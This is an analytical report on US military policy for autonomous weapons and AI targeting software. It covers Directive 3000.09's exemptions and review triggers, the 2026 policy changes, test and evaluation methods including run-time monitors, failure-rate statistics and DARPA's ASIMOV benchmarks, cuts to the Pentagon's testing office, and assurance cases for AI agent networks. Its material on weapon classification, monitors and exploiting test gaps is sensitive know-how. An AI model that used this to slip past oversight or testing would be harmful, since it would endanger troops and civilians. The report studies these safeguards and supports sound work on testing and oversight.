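It is hard to say how strict these reviews are. Shortly before the 2023 revision, Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the policy, confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review process. The main safeguard had therefore gone unused for about ten years. It may have discouraged reckless proposals, or developers may have kept to designs that did not need the review. The department said little about its reviews after the revision, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

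### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against objects arriving very fast or in large numbers
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels against equipment
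- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

Weapons exempt from senior review must still meet the directive's rules on design and testing, and officials must record why the exemption applies. The deputy secretary can also waive senior review in urgent military need, and the text sets no time limit on a waiver. The directive does not cover mines, cyber tools, unarmed vehicles or "systems that are not weapon systems".

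### The legal review and the British alternative

Lawyers carry out a separate weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but Pentagon policy requires similar reviews. Directive 3000.09 requires them when the military buys or modifies any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, including the exempt ones.

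A legal review can only be as good as the technical evidence the lawyers receive. A lawyer who was told that a missile recogniser was highly accurate, but not told the camera angle, would have no reason to object. Lawyers would probably have approved Patriot too, because a crew can use it lawfully. Its problem was that it mislabelled friendly aircraft too often in crowded skies, and measuring that is a job for testers.

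Britain, which is a party to the protocol, also has a broader policy, the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, published in 2024. It covers AI across defence, whether or not the AI is part of a weapon. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations and calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk. A program that only recommends targets therefore falls under the British rule from the start. The American directive is more demanding for the few weapons that need senior review, because three of the department's most senior officials must approve each one twice.

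### The earlier failures under the directive

Some of the systems in the earlier cases were not American, and the Pentagon has not said publicly how it would classify them. On a plain reading of the directive's 2023 text, only one of the six systems would clearly need senior review.

| System | Likely category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base | Operator-supervised defence | No |
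| Missile recogniser that shows targets to an operator | Part of a semi-autonomous weapon, or not a weapon | No |
| Armed version of the machine dogfighter that chooses its own targets | Autonomous weapon | Yes |
| Lavender | Decision-support system | No |
| Maven | Decision-support system | No |
| Language model that proposes targets | Decision-support system | No |

The exemption for defensive weapons depends on what the Pentagon intends a weapon to shoot at, so a Patriot battery meant to stop missiles keeps the exemption even if it also shoots down jets by mistake. A reviewer could question whether the 2003 system was "operator-supervised", which the directive defines as designed to let operators stop an attack before unacceptable damage occurs. The missile that killed Nathan White left its launcher before anyone could check the target's speed. But the definition refers to the design,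 so a weapon with a stop button might satisfy it even if crews don't have time to press the button. It is also less clear that the exemption covers a battery advancing with troops, because the text refers to the "static defense" of installations.

The Army's operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, and the Army kept it in service, so more testing would not have been enough. Nobody outside the programme had the power to refuse approval. Senior review gives officials that power, but the type of weapon that shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18 is exempt. There are good reasons for the exemption, including the speed of incoming missiles and armed forces' decades of experience with such defences. Even if review had been required, the three senior officials might have accepted the risk to friendly aircraft in order to stop Scuds.

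Reviewers would examine the armed dogfighter thoroughly, but the directive does not require developers to submit the objective they trained it on. Reviewers would find a missing collision penalty only if its effects showed up in tests or someone thought to ask about it.

Adding a sensor to the recogniser would trigger a new senior review only if it also substantially altered the algorithms, the targets or another item on the list of triggers. The rule on testing changes would cover the new sensor if the recogniser were part of a weapon. Even then, the directive sets no minimum accuracy, though it makes minimum thresholds for risk and reliability a research priority.

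### Whether targeting software is a weapon

Software that recommends targets can go without senior review in two ways. If it is part of a weapon, the directive counts "cuing potential targets to operators" as a semi-autonomous function, as long as an operator keeps control over which targets to attack. If it runs on a headquarters computer and isn't connected to a weapon, the Pentagon can treat it as outside the directive.

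The first route requires a person to select individual targets or a specific group, such as one formation of tanks. Approving a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model, does not count. But the definition sets no standard for how carefully the person must choose, so an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds meets it just as an analyst who spends a week on the name does.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should cover the whole "kill chain", including the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised the same gap in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, asking how an updated directive would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems, and which staff were working to reduce the risk to civilians.

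The Minab strike supports their position. Before fielding an autonomous weapon, senior reviewers must verify that someone is monitoring changes in its data inputs. The directive did not require this review for Maven because people approved each target. A similar check might have led someone to ask how old the target records were.

Others want smaller changes. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. Horowitz also called the directive's basic approach sound before the last revision. One practical reason for caution is that engineers, lawyers and allies have worked with the same core definition since 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two versions and found that the revision only removed the word "human" before "operator". Another reason is that if "weapon" included any software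 that influences a strike, it could cover weather forecasts and shared maps. The three officials could not review all of that properly and might start approving files as quickly as Lavender's reviewers did.

A narrower rule could keep the definition of an autonomous weapon and add a review for software that names or ranks targets. Less senior officials could conduct the review with independent testers, and refer a system to senior officials only if tests showed that operators rarely caught its mistakes. The level of review would then depend on how people use the software, which matters more for safety than whether it is connected to a launcher. But how carefully operators check the software's output can change within days, as it reportedly did in Gaza, so testers would have to repeat the tests during a war.

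### What changed in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's secondary name since September 2025. It tells staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. It also does not distinguish between a program that drafts emails and one that ranks targets, where imperfect alignment is far more dangerous.

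The strategy lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". It creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Directive 3000.09 is not set by law, so the board appears able to waive parts of it, although the directive itself gives that power to the deputy secretary. No public record shows that the board has done so. The strategy also calls for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of public release. If one of those models were part of a weapon, the directive would require tests after every update, and testers would have to finish each round in less than a month.

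In April the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine without publishing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says the doctrine describes current systems as ones where a human initiates actions. The doctrine envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future wars may require complete autonomy. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine does not conflict with Directive 3000.09, but a weapon that attacks under human monitoring is an autonomous weapon and would need senior review unless exempt.

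On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but it also requires systems to be reliable and controllable and orders standard methods for testing them.

The new directive was due by 3 September. By early December no new version appeared to be public. Outsiders can still examine only the 2023 text and cannot yet say what an update would change. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

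Other rules have changed faster. On 28 September Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that stop drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Officials must reuse earlier approvals and test results where they apply, and issue interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. The department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says the memo does not change the rules on using these weapons or allow anyone to compromise safety.

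Ten days may be enough for lawyers to review a familiar weapon with complete test data. The ten days start only when the lawyers have that data, which should encourage developers to supply it. Reusing approvals is riskier. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, services must not redo a weapon's safety review if its configuration and "use case" are the same as before, unless an important change has added a risk. If the use case is defined only as "shooting down small drones", an approval for an empty desert could carry over to a base beside a busy airport. That would recreate the base-rate problem that Patriot had over Iraq. Many of these weapons would also qualify for the defensive exemption from senior review, so the safety and legal reviews may be the main checks left.

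A corrected version of the memo followed in November. In *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Vincent (2026) reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force. The department's announcement includes no matching requirement to record the risk of approval. An unsure official therefore has a reason to approve, because refusing creates paperwork and draws attention from superiors.

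Congress may limit this freedom. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act that would turn the directive's review process into law, so the Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft also requires records of how weapons select targets and a central store of data on failures and near misses. Near-miss data would have been valuable for Patriot. The version the House committee approved leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered the Senate's rules far from certain to pass.

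### The argument for speed

Supporters of faster approval say that delay also kills people, because a base without a working defence against drones may lose soldiers while officials wait for a signature. They also argue that adversaries will not wait. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, has said that the department used too little AI in the past, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. Hegseth said that the department now treats barriers in testing as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He also pointed to Ukraine as evidence that armies must adapt their systems quickly, in Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

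The main reply, in Gallego's letter, is that hastily fielded weapons may kill American or allied troops and civilians, and that enemies may learn to trigger such accidents on purpose. If such an accident happened in an allied country, its government might close its bases or airspace to US forces, which could slow down a whole campaign.

Both sides are describing lives that could be lost, so it helps to put the costs in the same units. Suppose a new weapon would save a lives per day, and a test delays it by D days. Let q be the probability that the weapon has a serious fault, c the chance that the test finds it, and K the number of people the fault would kill before anyone corrected it in service. The test saves more lives than it costs when

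cqK > aD.

Suppose a counter-drone gun would save one life every 30 days, so delaying it for a 90-day test means three more deaths. If there is a one in ten chance that the gun has a fault that would kill 50 people, and the test has an 80% chance of finding it, the test prevents four deaths on average and is worth the wait. If the file then goes unread for another 60 days, the total delay leads to five deaths, and the process does more harm than good.

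These numbers are invented, and neither the January strategy nor Gallego's letter gives real ones. But the example suggests that the strongest case for speed is for cutting time spent waiting for signatures and repeating identical paperwork, neither of which finds faults. The case for cutting the tests themselves is much weaker. Interim approvals can help if they keep K small, for instance by confining the gun to a remote base until testing ends. For a system that plans 1,000 strikes a day, K could be very large, and a short delay would be easier to justify.

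The argument about adversaries also depends on whether the weapon works. An army that fields a recogniser with 25% accuracy a year before its rival has not gained a year's advantage. It may have gained one if the recogniser works well and paperwork is still delaying the rival, but it needs a test to know whether the recogniser works well.

Hegseth wants to do some of this testing in exercises and, when possible, in combat. Combat reveals problems that a test range cannot, but mistakes there can harm civilians and friendly troops. Under the directive, using even a prototype in real operations counts as fielding, so an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions would need senior approval before its first combat trial. This rule will matter more as the Pentagon builds its new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent,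 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by October 2027.

### Who decides that a model is reliable enough

In February and March 2026 the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against Anthropic. The company had refused contract changes that would have removed its limits on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. It argued that its models were not yet reliable enough for such weapons, so the dispute was partly about who decides whether a model is reliable enough.

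The government has a strong claim to the final decision. Commanders answer to elected leaders and know the mission, and an army cannot depend on a supplier that might withdraw a system during a war. The June memorandum requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or materially alter a system that forces rely on. The January strategy requires AI contracts to allow "any lawful use".

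That contract language settles who may choose how the model is used, but not whether the model is good enough for a given lawful use. The developer knows more than the buyer about how it trained the model and where the model tends to fail. If the developer could lose the contract for giving a warning, it may stop warning the Pentagon. The memorandum increases this risk by directing agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agencies can grant exceptions.

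The developer has a product and a reputation to protect, so it is not a neutral judge, and it may not know how a military has adapted its model. It is better for the developer to disclose what it knows, for testers independent of both the developer and the military to examine the finished system, and for a named official to accept the remaining risk in writing.

Section 1533 of the 2026 defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon to develop a framework for assessing AI models. Because the framework applies to models and not only to weapons, it could cover some of the software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. But assessing a model alone would miss faults that appear only when staff connect it to old target records or use it under pressure. The directive gives the Pentagon's operational test office a role in judging whether the weapons that office oversees have passed realistic tests.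 The Senate's draft would expand that role, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

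## The Pentagon's methods for testing autonomous systems

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests but gives testers little guidance on how to run them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) fills much of that gap. It focuses on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system and can change it fairly cheaply. Operational testing comes later, when ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions.

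The guidebook is mostly advice, and it covers only machines that act physically, so it would not cover Lavender, Maven or a language model that proposes targets. Its methods are general, though, and the Patriot and the Air Force's missile recogniser show what problems each method can find.

### Looking for faults

Testers always have more conditions to check than time to check them. In a designed experiment, they choose beforehand which conditions to vary and in which combinations, so that they can separate the effects. Changing one condition at a time is simpler, but it can miss a fault that needs two. If the Patriot computer strictly applied its two criteria for anti-radiation missiles, flight profile and a missing IFF reply, it would have labelled a friendly jet like this:

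| | IFF working | IFF failed |
|---|---|---|
| Level flight | Aircraft | Aircraft |
| Descent towards the battery | Aircraft | Missile |

A tester who started with level flight and working IFF, then changed one condition at a time, would fly three of the four combinations and find nothing wrong.

Testing every combination of ten conditions, each present or absent, would take 1,024 runs. Six well-chosen runs can cover every pair of settings at least once, but they would miss some faults that need three conditions and any fault that appears only intermittently. The department therefore recommends testing in rounds and using the results of each round to choose the next tests.

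For the missile recogniser, testing all eight combinations of sensor, angle and number of missiles would have shown how much each change reduced accuracy. However, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, doubt that designed experiments can guarantee adequate coverage of a complex autonomous system. They wrote for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research centre that advises the Pentagon. They worry that such a system can be in too many states to test, and that a small change in its inputs can greatly change its behaviour. Good results at two camera angles therefore do not guarantee a good result at an angle between them.

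Simulation lets testers try far more cases than live testing does. The department advises them to run the weapon's actual software in a government-owned simulator, then repeat some scenarios live and compare the results. They should compare the spread as well as the average. If a simulated radar always detects a missile at 40 kilometres and the real one detects it anywhere between 20 and 60, the averages may match, but some real crews will have half the expected warning.

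A simulator can also leave out the cause of an accident. If it modelled each Patriot battery alone, it would never show the false tracks that neighbouring radars could produce, however many flights it ran. A live trial could expose the omission if it used two neighbouring batteries, but results from a single battery would match the simulator's and increase confidence in it.

In adversarial testing, people or software play an enemy and look for ways to make the system fail. The Marines who approached DARPA's detector under a cardboard box did this informally. The same method can also find failures that could happen by accident, without an enemy. Testers could let a program steer a simulated friendly jet and reward it whenever the Patriot computer labels the jet a missile. The program would probably find the silent descent, and perhaps other dangerous flight paths that nobody had considered.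 Testers would have to limit it to paths that real pilots fly, or it would produce many unrealistic ones.

Testers who find a failure still need to learn its cause. Sparrow and colleagues divide a machine's decision into perceiving, reasoning and selecting an action, and point out that a wrong action can come from any of these or from a faulty sensor. The department recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which means building in recorders that log the sensor readings, the system's internal picture of the situation and the path to its decision. After the loss of Nathan White's F/A-18, engineers with a working recorder could probably have told whether to repair Patriot's classification rules or its radar processing.

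Testers can learn less from logs when the system is a neural network. A record of the missile recogniser's class scores would have shown that it was overconfident, but not whether it was responding to the missile or to the ground around it. The department accepts that the volume of data can overwhelm testers, and that they may need additional tools to explain such software.

### Limiting the faults that remain

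Run-time assurance, which kept the X-62A within its flight limits, uses a simple monitor to override any action that would break a fixed rule. On a Patriot battery, such a monitor could block any launch at a supposed ballistic missile that was flying no faster than a jet. If Riggs's sources were right that the speed display would have exposed the mistake, this rule would probably have saved White. The rule might not have saved the Tornado's crew, because their jet met the computer's criteria for a different kind of missile.

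The department says testers can accept weaker evidence about the complex software once they have validated the monitor. That is reasonable for an aircraft's flight controls, where the monitor can fall back on a safe manoeuvre. An air-defence battery has no equally safe fallback, since holding fire may let a real missile through. Testers therefore need strong evidence about the battery's monitor, including how often it blocks a necessary shot.

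Continuous testing runs from the first prototype until the system leaves service. If the Army had rerun the same few hundred friendly flight paths after every Patriot upgrade, it would have known how many the new version still mislabelled. Automated tests like these would also have suited the Maven recognisers that contractors retrained overnight for Ukraine. But developers who see the same scenarios repeatedly may tune the software to pass them, so testers need to keep some secret and replace them regularly. The Pentagon admits that its policy does not always support continuous testing.

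Under task-based certification, officials approve a system for particular tasks and add others as evidence accumulates. They might have certified the missile recogniser to find a single missile at a slant. Using it from overhead would have been a new task that needed its own tests. They might have certified Patriot to engage ballistic missiles automatically, but not to identify anti-radiation missiles near a friendly airfield.

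A certificate's protection depends on how narrowly officials define the task. A certificate to "defend the base" would also have covered the Tornado's approach. A commander under attack may still use an uncertified function because the alternative looks worse, so officials should specify in the certificate who can authorise that.

### Starting from the unsafe command

Engineers have traditionally looked for hazards by asking which part might break and what would happen next. This method would have identified a power loss in the Tornado's IFF, but it could easily have missed the danger in Patriot's classification rule, because the rule worked as designed. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) instead treats safety as a problem of control and starts from commands that could cause harm. McCarthy's study of the Tornado shootdown used a related approach.

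The department follows the four steps in a 2018 handbook by Leveson and Thomas. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In the Patriot example, the loss is the death of a friendly crew, and the hazard is an interceptor flying towards a friendly aircraft. The analysts then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. In a Patriot battalion, officers direct the batteries, and each battery's computer and crew control its launchers. Feedback comes from the radar, IFF and other units.

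In the third step, analysts take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities:

| Problem with the command "engage" | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | An enemy missile hits the base |
| Someone or something gives it when it is unsafe | The track is a friendly aircraft |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The battery fires before anyone checks the track's speed |
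| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The interceptor keeps homing after the crew recognises a friend |

The last step is to find the causes. For "engage issued while the track is a friendly aircraft", the events of 2003 suggest at least four:

- The aircraft's IFF has failed, and the battery treats its silence as a sign of an enemy.
- Neighbouring radars create a false missile track near the aircraft.
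- The battery has no link to headquarters, so nobody there can correct the label.
- An officer tells the launchers to get ready without realising that the batteries are in automatic mode.

Analysts turn each cause into a design rule and a test of that rule. For the silent aircraft, the rule could be that a battery must not engage a descending aircraft merely because it fails to answer IFF. The test would put an ordinary crew, cut off from headquarters, in a realistic simulator. Friendly aircraft with failed IFF would make 300 descents towards a nearby airfield, mixed with normal traffic and simulated missiles. To pass, the crew and computer together would have to hold fire in all 300 descents and still engage at least 95% of the missiles, so that a battery that never fired would fail.

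The guidebook's best evidence for STPA is a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas. Experts applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the aircraft had passed its mandatory safety reviews but before it flew. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. The problems included unclear handovers between the human and the machine, and a manoeuvre for returning control to the human that might have been unsafe.

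The case study does not show how many accidents those changes prevented, or how many of the issues another team would have found with a different method. STPA's results also vary with the skill of the analysts, and they include no probabilities, so testers can use them to identify silent descents as something to test but not to work out how many to run.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Testers commonly look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

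(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

With no failures, the 300 descents in the Patriot test would therefore support a claim that the crew and computer fire wrongly in fewer than 1% of such cases. One failure would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Much lower rates are impractical to demonstrate. At ten live trials a day, 30,000 trials would take more than eight years. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties over Iraq, and showing that a battery would wrongly engage no more than one in that many friendly flights would take about 123,000 trials without a failure.

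The Pentagon accepts some claims that nobody could test directly. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of systems containing explosives or other energetic materials, which the Pentagon fields after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million, or even one in ten million. Engineers can support such figures with their knowledge of the materials and safety mechanisms. They have much less knowledge of this kind about neural networks, so any argument that a neural network has a very low failure rate needs closer examination.

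The 3/n bound applies only if the trials represent the conditions of use. Suppose a system handles every ordinary friendly flight correctly but wrongly engages 20% of silent descents. If 1% of the test flights are silent descents, the failure rate in testing is 0.2%, and 300 trials have a better than even chance of all succeeding. If they do, the testers would report a failure rate below 1%, which is true for their mix of flights. In a war where 10% of friendly flights are silent descents, the rate would be 2%. This change in the mix of flights is a simple form of distribution shift. Testing 300 silent descents separately would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

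Sparrow and colleagues warn that the right mix for autonomous systems is likely to be unknown even when no enemy is trying to change it. Testers can also overcount their trials. If a simulator gives the same result every time it runs a scenario, 300 repeats count as one trial. A software update can also invalidate the earlier count, because those trials tested a different program.

### When every copy fails together

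The statistics are more misleading when every copy of a system shares a flaw, because the copies may all fail at the same time across a whole force, as Sparrow and colleagues warn. Suppose an army has 60 batteries and each makes a wrong engagement on 1% of days, for an average of 0.6 a day across the army. If the errors are independent, three or more will occur on only about 2% of days, and after the first, commanders have time to take the other batteries out of automatic mode. If all 60 react to the same trigger, the average is still 0.6, but in a typical 100 days there are 60 wrong engagements on one day and none on the other 99.

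A software update or the arrival of an unfamiliar type of friendly aircraft could trigger a design flaw shared across batteries. Spreading 300 trials over 60 batteries would help to find loose cables and other defects in individual machines, but it would do little to find a shared flaw unless the trials also covered a wide range of conditions.

Testers should therefore also expose a group of machines to the same unusual condition at once, then count how many fail and measure how long people take to stop the rest. That delay matters, as the slow order to stop in the Gettysburg case shows. An armed force can also reduce the danger by installing each update on a few batteries first, though the others then keep their known faults for longer.

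### Scoring ethical difficulty

An air-defence battery clearly should not fire on a friendly jet, but it is much harder to say what an autonomous weapon should do about a missile launcher beside a clinic. DARPA's ASIMOV research programme is trying to create benchmarks for these harder decisions. Its call for bids, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), planned two phases of 12 months each.

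ASIMOV measures the ethical difficulty of a scenario and the readiness of a weapon's software to handle it. Contractors start from the Pentagon's five principles for AI, that it be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They break each principle down into things an evaluator can observe, such as whether the software checked a no-strike list, estimated civilian harm, considered another target or could break off an attack.

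A simulator then produces many progressively harder versions of a scenario. For example, the launcher might first stand in an empty desert and later beside the clinic, while communications fail and the rules of engagement change. The software gets a readiness level for each principle, on a scale modelled on the one engineers use for the maturity of new technology. Evaluators also need "test ports", which give them access to the software's intermediate steps, so they can tell whether it spared the clinic because it recognised the danger or because it failed to see the launcher.

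DARPA set targets for the benchmark to score 80% of cases accurately after the first phase and 95% after the second. When small details of a scenario change, it should return the correct level 68% of the time at first and 95% later. Contractors must also reduce the number of measurements the benchmark needs. These targets make the benchmark more practical, but someone still has to decide which level is correct.

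ASIMOV also does not aim to measure how accurately a weapon recognises objects. Software could reason well enough to earn a good ASIMOV score and still attack a milk tanker that it had mistaken for a launcher, so its recognition would need a separate test.

DARPA (2024) announced seven contractors: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales. It said they were exploring several theoretical frameworks, but did not describe each company's method. More detail has come from some of the teams:

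- CoVar is building test software called GEARS, in which users design scenarios and examine dilemmas as conflicts between values.
- Duality AI (2025), a simulation company, is working with both CoVar and Kitware.
- The University of New South Wales is working with Arizona State University on a framework for measuring ethical readiness, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025).
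- Saab has a joint team with MIT.

Few results from DARPA's ASIMOV programme appear to have been published. In January 2026 the programme's page, *ASIMOV*, still described only its aims. In May 2026 DARPA-funded researchers published *REBAR* ("Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness"). Its name uses ASIMOV's vocabulary, so it is probably a product of the programme.

One objection to this approach is that a single score can hide a moral disagreement. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon that weighs protecting its own forces against proportionality. The weapon would run many simulated scenarios, derive the weights itself and then decide whether to fire. Suppose weapon A scores 9 for protecting its own troops and 5 for sparing civilians, while weapon B scores 6 and 8. With equal weights, both get 7. If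 protecting troops counts for 70% of the total, A gets 7.8 and B gets 6.6. If it counts for 30%, A gets 6.2 and B gets 7.4. The equal totals hide that the two weapons would behave differently near a clinic, and testing cannot establish which weights are right.

DARPA's design partly addresses this. DARPA keeps a separate level for each principle, asks bidders to explain their weights and has an outside group advise on ethical, legal and social questions. T. J. Klausutis, the programme manager, has said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". He hopes the work will at least help people agree on goals and on what to ask next.

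Separate levels do not remove the problem, because protecting troops and sparing civilians could both count towards "responsible". Publishing each judge's grades and reasons would be better. If military lawyers, commanders and humanitarian experts all fail a weapon in the same scenario, there is a strong case for rejecting it. If they disagree, a named official, not a weighting formula, should decide openly. Neither the judges nor the official should be able to trade away a legal duty such as distinction for a higher score elsewhere.

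### Test capacity in 2025 and 2026

The armed services run most tests of autonomous systems themselves. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees their operational tests and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons.

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office in a memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025). He wrote that a review had found redundant and non-essential work that made it harder to deliver the best weapons quickly. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), the order cut the office from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader.

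Some of the civilian posts have since returned. Figures in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The land warfare team recovered least, going from 19 posts to four and then five. The number of weapon programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even so, there were nearly four programmes for each authorised civilian post in January 2026, compared with about three before the cuts.

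In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), critics in Congress quoted GAO's findings that the staff remaining after the cuts had taken on programmes in fields they did not know well. The order also ended IDA analysts' support for the office, and staff lost access to IDA's central store of test data for about two months. GAO concluded that the changes increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The letter's figure of 126 civilian posts before the cuts does not match GAO's table.

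The office also does not oversee many new weapons. According to the letter, in February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects in a faster buying process for prototypes and quick fielding. GAO reported concerns that the services might be using such routes to avoid operational tests. An earlier GAO review had found that Pentagon policies for most weapons spending largely did not provide for involving testers early, which the 2025 guidebook treats as essential for autonomous systems.

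The cuts may not make every weapon less safe, since the services still have their own testers. Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might suffer but that safety might not (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025). Patriot's history is a reason to doubt this, since the Army kept the system in service despite its own test results. An independent office is most useful in a case like that, when a service already has the evidence but also has a strong interest in going ahead.

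Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. According to the letter, by May 2026 the Pentagon had still provided no analysis to justify the cuts, and by the end of July the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website.

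## Assurance cases for networks of AI agents in command

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously search intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own sources, tools and subtasks. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the agents do not select or strike targets on their own and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding.

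MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that units will use a common network of agents instead of building their own tools, and that its first uses will be military decision-making and "predictive targeting". Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) says the aim is to put agents inside command systems such as Maven. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that Maven had more than 100,000 users by September, about twice as many as in January. A faulty agent there could therefore mislead many people quickly.

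As decision-support software, Agent Network probably falls outside both the senior reviews of Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's 2025 test guidebook. No test plan or test results appear to be public. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, mentioned the project to Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) but did not describe how anyone would test it. He also said the department had deployed more than 60,000 agents of other kinds. A defence official outside the programme told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026).

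### Claims, evidence and argument

An assurance case is a structured way of showing that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It consists of claims about what must be true of the system, evidence from tests, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims in real use.

Suppose an army wants an agent to warn planners when a listed target has passed into civilian use. The claim could be that the agent flags at least 95% of such sites. For evidence, testers hide 300 converted sites in a copy of the target database, and the agent flags 294 of them. That result would be unlikely if the true rate were below 96%. (The army would need a second claim about false warnings, since an agent that flagged every site would score 100%.)

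The argument has to include reasons to expect that the agent would do as well in a war. These might be that the 300 test sites resemble real ones, that the agent will receive equally recent satellite images, and that it still works as it did in the test. If the war delays new images by three weeks, the agent may miss many more sites, even though every number in the test report is correct.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that the argument is the weak part of the assurance case for AI agents. They screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, extracted 240 test practices, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They then identified the assumptions about the system under test that each practice relies on, and found eight that agents weaken. These fall into four groups: that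 testers can specify the system in advance, that it stays stable, that testers can judge it from its parts, and that people can supervise it.

### What the usual tests take for granted

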